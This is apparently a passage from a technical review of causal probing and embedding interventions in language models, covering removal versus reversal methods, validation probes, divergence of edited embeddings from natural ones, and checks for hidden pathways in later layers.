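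These results come from a February 2025 preprint, and some of its conclusions have since changed. In the abstract of the version published in December 2025, Canby and colleagues report that non-linear edits are "almost always more reliable" than linear ones, and they no longer include the preprint's claim that removal is far less reliable than reversal. AlterRep's lead in the last layer is therefore not a good reason to choose it by default.

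The ranking also does not carry over to other models. Khorasani and colleagues computed the same scores for agreement sentences in the last layer of two decoders. The last row is their own method, which relies on the model's output instead of a probe.

| Method | Llama-3-8B: completeness | Llama-3-8B: selectivity | Llama-3-8B: reliability | Pythia-70M: completeness | Pythia-70M: selectivity | Pythia-70M: reliability |
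|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlterRep | 0.95 | 0.65 | 0.77 | 1.00 | 0.32 | 0.49 |
| FGSM | 0.58 | 0.33 | 0.42 | 0.44 | 1.00 | 0.61 |
| Own method | 0.94 | 0.81 | 0.87 | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.89 |

AlterRep is well ahead of FGSM in Llama but behind it in Pythia. FGSM's higher score in Pythia comes from leaving the nearest noun alone, although it changed the subject's number less than halfway. An experimenter who wanted to avoid a false null result would still do better with AlterRep there. (PGD scored 0.47 in Llama. For Pythia, the paper gives both 0.61 and 0.47, and the second figure may be a copying error, since the row it belongs to repeats the Llama results.)

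### Is removal itself the problem?

INLP and AlterRep used the same classifiers in the BERT experiment, but INLP's completeness was 0.33 and AlterRep's was 1.00. Canby and colleagues argue that the difference comes from removal itself, not from INLP in particular. Every English subject is either singular or plural, so no real sentence corresponds to an embedding without grammatical number, and the validation probes were never trained on one. A reversed embedding at least corresponds to a real sentence, the one with "boys" in place of "boy".

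Editing text poses a similar problem. *Walk the Talk?* (2025), which tests whether language models explain their answers faithfully, notes that deleting a person's race from a question may fail because the model can infer it from the name. If the question states a different race, the model may use that instead of inferring one.

But INLP's low score also depends on the target that Canby and colleagues chose for removal, a probability of 0.5 for each value. A validation probe trained on sentences with 70% singular subjects might assign "singular" a probability of 0.7 when the embedding contains no information about number. Completeness would then be 1 − 2 × 0.2 = 0.6, even for a perfect removal.

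The formula also measures the probe's confidence, not how much information its output contains about the subject. If the probe gave "singular" a probability of 0.9 for every sentence after a removal, its output would contain no information about the subject, but completeness would be only 0.2. INLP's average of 0.33 means that the probe still gave one of the two values a probability of about 0.83 on average, but it doesn't show how often that value was correct.

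Canby and colleagues defend the target of 0.5 by pointing out that the language model is frozen too, so causal probing is concerned with what the existing model does with the embedding, not whether a new probe could learn to recover the property. This is a good reason not to judge removal by new probes alone, but it doesn't show that the ideal output is 0.5. Solinsky and Pakhomov's results suggest that some decoders treat a noun without a plural mark as singular. In such a model, a perfect removal would produce a singular noun, and if the validation probe correctly gave "singular" a probability of 1, completeness would be zero.

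The comparison also left out LEACE and mean projection, the two methods that passed the controls INLP failed when Dobrzeniecka and colleagues re-ran amnesic probing in 2025. They trained new linear probes after the removal, and accuracy on coarse parts of speech fell from 92% to 24% with mean projection and 26% with LEACE, below the 32% from always guessing the most common label. These figures measure what a new probe can learn, so they can't be compared directly with completeness. LEACE might still score low on completeness, because its guarantee covers newly trained linear classifiers, not the confidence of an existing one, and the main validation probes were non-linear. The experiment therefore shows only that two older removal methods score badly on grammatical number by this measure.

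Removal may also make more sense for other properties. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) examines how models keep track of objects put into and taken out of boxes. It uses probes to find a signal that marks an object as taken out of its box, then deletes that signal by projection, one layer at a time. An object that nobody has touched presumably lacks this signal, so the edited embedding plausibly resembles one that real text would produce.

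The study judged the edit by the text the model then generated. The edit succeeded only if the model listed the removed object again and kept listing the other objects in the box. These two requirements check for completeness and selectivity without a validation probe. Deleting the signal worked at the word for the object but not at the label of the box, although probes had found a signal in both places.

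### Checking probes with probes

Validation probes have the same weaknesses as other probes. In the embedding (3, −2, 3), the first and third coordinates both encode the subject's number, but the model uses only the first. The probe that guides the edit and the validation probe might both learn the third. Reversing that coordinate would then give a completeness close to 1 but leave the verb unchanged. Training the two probes on different sentences doesn't prevent this, because both sets of sentences contain the same redundancy.

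Using several kinds of validation probe helps a little. Canby and colleagues also tried linear probes and found the same ranking of methods in every layer, although the scores changed. With linear probes, INLP and RLACE looked more complete and less selective, as expected when both the edit and the check are linear. A non-linear probe is the stricter test of completeness. Davies and Khakzar mention another argument for using one, which is that a probe built more like the model gives a better idea of what the model can use. But a non-linear probe could also find traces that the model cannot use, which would understate how completely the edit removed the information the model can use.

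The validation probe also has to be accurate. In BERT's last layer, Canby and colleagues report accuracies of 99.4% for the subject's number and 88.4% for the nearest noun's number. However, 81.5% of the nearest nouns were singular, so always guessing "singular" would be nearly as accurate. The selectivity scores in the table above therefore depend on a probe that detected only limited information about the nearest noun, and they would not reflect damage to information the probe couldn't detect.

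The experiment also covers only one model and two properties with two values each. About 83% of the test sentences had no prepositional phrase before the verb, so they could not contribute to selectivity. An edit might erase the tense of the sentence or the meaning of "boy" and still be perfectly selective by this measure. The formulas allow for any number of other properties, but they average the results, so the score would still be high if an edit preserved nine properties and destroyed one. It is safer to report each property separately and to check the model's predictions for unrelated words, as Hao and Linzen did with prepositions.

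A perfect selectivity score may simply mean that the other property never varied. Khorasani and colleagues also tested grammatical tasks from CausalGym, where the second property was the type of the most recent preposition. On several of these tasks, every method scored exactly 1 in both models, probably because the sentences come from templates. All or nearly all of them would then have the same type of preposition, and no edit could change the probe's prediction.

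Some properties can't be separated by discarding sentences, however many are available. In grammatical present-tense English, a plural subject always has a plural verb, so a probe at the blank can't distinguish "the subject is plural" from "the next word is a plural verb". The method that Khorasani and colleagues introduced targets only the verb and uses no information about the subject, yet it scored 0.94 and 0.93 for completeness on the subject's number when measured with the validation probes. Training a validation probe on past-tense sentences, as Ravfogel and colleagues did with their classifiers, could help separate the two properties. If that probe also detects the change, the edit is more likely to have affected the subject's number and not just the choice of verb.

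## Checking that the altered embedding is one the model could produce

An edit can score perfectly for completeness and selectivity and still mislead, because later layers may process an unfamiliar embedding in ways they never process real text. In the invented example, suppose that the first coordinate averages −3 for plural subjects, with a standard deviation of 1. The embedding for "The boy with the key" is (3, 2). With α = 1, AlterRep moves this embedding to (−3, 2), which is typical of a plural subject. With α = 4, AlterRep moves it to (−12, 2), nine standard deviations from the average. Both edits reverse the subject's number and leave the nearest noun's number unchanged.

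Now imagine a second model that chooses the verb from the nearest noun. It predicts "locks" if the following score is positive, and "lock" if it is negative:

x₂ − max(0, −x₁ − 8)

In real sentences, x₁ is almost never below −8, so the second term is zero and only the nearest noun matters. With α = 1, the score stays at 2 and the verb stays "locks", so the experimenter correctly concludes that the model doesn't use the subject's number. With α = 4, the score is 2 − 4 = −2 and the verb changes to "lock", so the experimenter wrongly concludes that the model does use it.

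### Ordinary values in unusual combinations

An interchange intervention takes its values from a real sentence, but the result can still be unlike any real embedding. Grant, Han, Tartaglini and Potts prove this in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. Suppose the natural embeddings fill a disc of radius 1, so that (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both on its edge. Copying the first coordinate of (1, 0) into (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the disc, √2 (about 1.41) from the centre. No swap can go farther, because neither coordinate of a point in the disc exceeds 1.

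More generally, every swap produces a natural embedding only if the set of natural embeddings contains every combination of the values its coordinates take. We can build any such combination by swapping in one coordinate at a time, so if every swap stays inside the set, the combination must be inside it. If the set is convex (it contains the straight line between any two of its points), it must be a box with sides parallel to the axes.

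Grant and colleagues also measured the divergence of three common kinds of edit in Llama-based models with 7 or 8 billion parameters:

- adding the difference between two average embeddings
- replacing an embedding with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction of it
- swapping subspaces found by a variant of DAS

Grant and colleagues used the earth mover's distance, which is the smallest average distance the points in one set must move to turn it into the other. All three kinds of edit produced embeddings that were farther from the natural embeddings than a matching set of natural embeddings was. The autoencoder's reconstructions diverged even though nobody had changed a feature. Grant and colleagues don't conclude that the studies using these methods were wrong, since that depends on what each study claimed.

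Requiring an altered embedding to match a real one exactly would be too strict. *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (2026) examines steering, which means adding a fixed vector to a model's embeddings to change its behaviour. It proves that, in a realistically initialised model, embeddings shifted by a random vector almost surely don't match those of any prompt, and argues that this extends to trained models. An experimenter therefore needs to know whether the difference from real embeddings affects the conclusion.

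### Harmless and harmful divergence

Divergence is harmless if it doesn't affect later computation. The simplest case is a change along directions that the next layer's weights multiply by zero. Another case can arise when two properties vary together. Suppose a network has a coordinate a that is either low or high, and a coordinate b that is about 1 when a is low and about 4 when a is high. Copying b from a "low" input into a "high" one pairs a high a with a b of 1, which never happens naturally. But if the next layer uses only the sign of b, the output is the same as with a b of 4. Similarly, the first invented model gives the same output when x₁ is −12 as when it is −3, because it uses only the sign of x₁.

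Later layers may also remove some of the difference. *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins* (2026) proposes that natural embeddings lie in separate regions, and that successive layers pull a disturbed embedding back into one of them. On this account, steering works by moving an embedding from one region to another.

Harmful divergence produces its effect through computation that doesn't occur on real input. Grant and colleagues illustrate it with a network that assigns four-coordinate embeddings to class A or class B, using three units:

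u₁ = max(0, 0.75h₁ + 0.25h₂ + 0.5h₄ − 0.5)  
u₂ = max(0, h₂ − 0.5)  
u₃ = max(0, h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄)

If the units add up to more than zero, the network predicts A. Each class has two natural embeddings. The class A average minus the class B average is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), and adding this difference to a class B embedding should turn it into a class A embedding.

| Embedding | u₁ | u₂ | u₃ | Sum |
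|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| A: (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| B: (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B: (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| First B after the edit: (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Second B after the edit: (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

Both edits produce the intended answer, but the first works only through u₃, which is zero for every natural embedding. Grant and colleagues call this a hidden pathway. Makelov and colleagues described another example, the inactive pathway in subspace swaps.

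To confirm this, they project the first edited embedding onto the line between the two natural class A embeddings and find that the network no longer predicts A. This check is less convincing than it looks, because the network would have failed to predict A there even without a hidden pathway. The projected point is (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), the average of the two class A embeddings, where all three units are zero.

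An edit can also cause changes that the test doesn't measure. Grant and colleagues add a third class, C, and a context value that makes C more likely. When the context value is 0, the first edited embedding gives class A, as intended. When it is 0.9, the same embedding gives class C, although no natural embedding does so at that value. An experimenter who tested only at 0 would miss this. With language models, experimenters can guard against this problem by trying the edit in several sentence templates and checking words other than the two verbs.

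Whether a divergence is harmful depends on the claim. If an experimenter claims only that an edit can control the verb, it doesn't matter whether the edit works through a hidden pathway. But if the claim is that the model uses the subject's number when it processes ordinary text, a hidden pathway invalidates the evidence. Similarly, a disturbance that later layers cancel is a problem for claims about what those layers compute, but not for claims about the model's output.

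### Training an edit to stay close to real embeddings

To reduce divergence, Grant and colleagues add a penalty, the counterfactual latent loss, to the training of DAS. For each swap, they find natural embeddings that already have the intended values, such as those from real sentences with a plural subject and a singular nearest noun, and average them. If h′ is the edited embedding and c is the average, the penalty is

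½‖h′ − c‖² − ½ cos(h′, c)

This loss is lowest when the two vectors are close together and point the same way. A weight, ε, sets how much it counts relative to the usual DAS loss, which rewards only the right output.

In the 7-billion-parameter model, small values of ε reduced the earth mover's distance without lowering interchange intervention accuracy (IIA). Grant and colleagues had to generate a matching input for each swap, because the task involved continuous values and the existing data contained few exact matches.

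They then trained the alignment using only the penalty, applied just to the subspaces being swapped, on a small network that sorted simulated embeddings into ten classes. With the penalty instead of the usual loss, divergence along the two relevant coordinates fell from 0.032 to 0.007, while IIA went from 99.7% to 99.9%. Because this version doesn't train on the network's output, it can't have succeeded by learning to force the right answer.

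Alignments learned with the penalty also did better when trained on four closely spaced classes and tested on four widely spaced ones, or the reverse. Across 30 training runs, alignments with more divergence transferred less well (R² = 0.73). The runs used different losses, though, so divergence may not be the only reason.

Grant and colleagues caution that a smaller divergence doesn't rule out hidden pathways. The target is also an average of natural embeddings, and their four-coordinate example shows that such an average can behave unlike any of the embeddings in it.

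### Varying the strength and comparing with real sentences

An experimenter can repeat the edit at several strengths and mark which strengths keep the embedding within the range of real ones. The first invented model changes its verb at every positive α. The second changes it only when α exceeds 3.3, where the embedding is more than seven standard deviations from the average plural subject. An effect that appears only outside the natural range is weak evidence that the model uses the property. Control sentences can also reveal this problem, as they did for AlterRep at an α of 6 or 8.

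*Why Steering Works* models this trade-off by assuming that outputs become steadily less reliable as an edit moves the embeddings away from the natural region. *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations* (2026) also describes how stronger edits can degrade the text, and uses a diffusion model (a network trained to turn noisy data into realistic data) to move the edited embeddings back. This could undo part of the edit, so the experimenter should rerun the validation probes afterwards.

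For a property with more than two values, a straight-line edit may give an embedding the model could not produce, whatever the edit's strength. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) tested edits on questions such as "What is four days after Monday?" Edits along the curved surface where natural embeddings lie gave outputs closer to the model's normal ones than straight-line edits did.

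When the counterfactual sentence exists, the most direct check is to run the model on it and compare its embedding with the edited one. Suppose "The boys with the key" gives (−3.4, 2.1). The edit with α = 1 produces an embedding 0.4 away from this, and the edit with α = 4 produces one 8.6 away. The unedited embedding is 6.4 away, so the stronger edit moves the embedding farther from that of the real plural sentence. To judge whether 0.4 is small enough, the experimenter also needs the typical distance between the embeddings of two real plural sentences. It is also useful to compare later layers and the full set of output probabilities, since a small difference at the edited layer can grow.

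This check is least available where editing embeddings has the clearest advantage over rewriting text. For Tucker and colleagues' ambiguous sentences, the experimenter can compare the edited embedding only with embeddings of unambiguous versions of the sentences, whose wording or punctuation differs. An embedding with grammatical number removed has no real counterpart either. In the invented example, removing number gives (0, 2), three standard deviations from the average plural subject.

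### Measuring the distance

The Mahalanobis distance measures how far an embedding is from the average in standard deviations, allowing for correlations between coordinates. It can therefore detect an unusual combination of values that are each ordinary on their own. Like other distances, it is harder to interpret when there are many coordinates.

*reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026) includes this check in a software library for reward models, which score a chat system's answers during training. The library flags an edited activation whose distance is above 2. It then labels the divergence harmless if the edit changed the score by less than 10% of the original difference between the two answers, and harmful otherwise.

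The first rule's threshold of 2 would flag practically every embedding. By Nadaf's formula, a typical natural embedding with 4,096 independent, normally distributed coordinates has a distance of about √4096 = 64. A better threshold would come from real embeddings that the experimenter did not use to fit the average and the correlations. The second rule would label almost any successful edit harmful once it had been flagged, since a successful edit is supposed to have a large effect. Nadaf describes the check as a partial mitigation.

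Grant and colleagues propose a test that separates the divergence from the intended change. It fits a flat surface through the nearest natural embeddings of the intended class, takes the part of the edited embedding that lies outside this surface, and adds that part to many natural embeddings. If the model's outputs barely change, the test classes the divergence as harmless.

### Checking the later layers

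In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) tested such checks on edits for which they knew what the checks should find. They planted hidden pathways in GPT-2 small, two Pythia models and Qwen2.5-7B. The pathways were inactive on every test prompt, so the models' normal decisions didn't change. By switching the pathways off, they could identify the edits that had produced the right answer only because of these pathways.

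They also introduced a test of the later layers. It repeats the edited run while keeping each neuron in those layers within the range it has in natural runs with the same answer, and measures how much of the preference for that answer disappears. A second version first moves each layer's activity towards natural examples, so it can also detect unusual combinations of neuron activity.

The table gives the results for subject–verb agreement as ranges over the four models. Each score is the probability that a check ranks an edit that worked through a planted pathway above one that worked normally, so random ranking would score 0.5.

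| Check | Pathway takes single neurons out of their natural range | Only the combination of neurons is unnatural |
|---|---|---|
| Distance to the nearest natural embedding | 0.22–0.62 | 0.20–0.54 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.28–0.82 | 0.30–0.68 |
| Grant and colleagues' test | 0.68–0.87 | 0.46–0.59 |
| Later neurons kept in range | 0.88–1.00 | 0.63–0.94 |
| Later layers moved towards natural examples | 0.87–0.99 | 0.75–0.90 |

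An edited embedding's distance from natural embeddings, measured at the edited layer, is a poor guide to whether the edit's success is genuine. In Qwen, the edits that worked through a planted pathway were usually closer to natural embeddings than the genuine successes were. Liu and Chen suggest that a hidden pathway can let a small, ordinary-looking change reverse the model's decision, while a genuine reversal often needs a larger change.

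The scores in the first column are high partly because keeping neurons in range nearly switches off that kind of pathway. The second column is the harder test, and on a separate task with gendered pronouns, neither version worked for such pathways in Qwen. Both versions also cover only neurons at the last token, so they would miss a pathway that runs through attention or another position.

DAS often found the planted pathways by itself. Liu and Chen trained it on the agreement task in models with pathways of the first kind. Those pathways supplied most of the preference in at most 7% of DAS's successes in GPT-2, but in 47–76% of them in Qwen. On the pronoun task, the share was 81–100% across all four models. A penalty on unnatural activity in later layers reduced that share in GPT-2 from almost 100% to under 5%, but Liu and Chen did not try it on the larger models.

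The results for unmodified models are more reassuring. Liu and Chen counted a successful edit as suspicious if keeping later neurons in range removed more than the model's typical preference between the two answers. For whole-embedding swaps, ordinary DAS and differences between averages, an average of at most 0.8% of successes were suspicious in any model and task. Some of the differences between averages were multiplied by as much as 5, so strong edits don't necessarily push later neurons out of range. The experiments did not include BERT or AlterRep.

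In models with planted pathways, the same criterion detected 80–94% of the edits that depended on out-of-range neurons, but at most 2.6% of those that depended on unusual combinations. The low rate in unmodified models therefore rules out only the first kind with any confidence.

Liu and Chen also found an exception in Qwen. They barred DAS from using the direction it normally finds and the direction of greatest variation, then retrained it on agreement. It rarely succeeded, but 49 of its 154 successes were suspicious. They treat these as candidates for hidden pathways, because the unmodified model had no planted pathway that they could switch off to confirm the cause.
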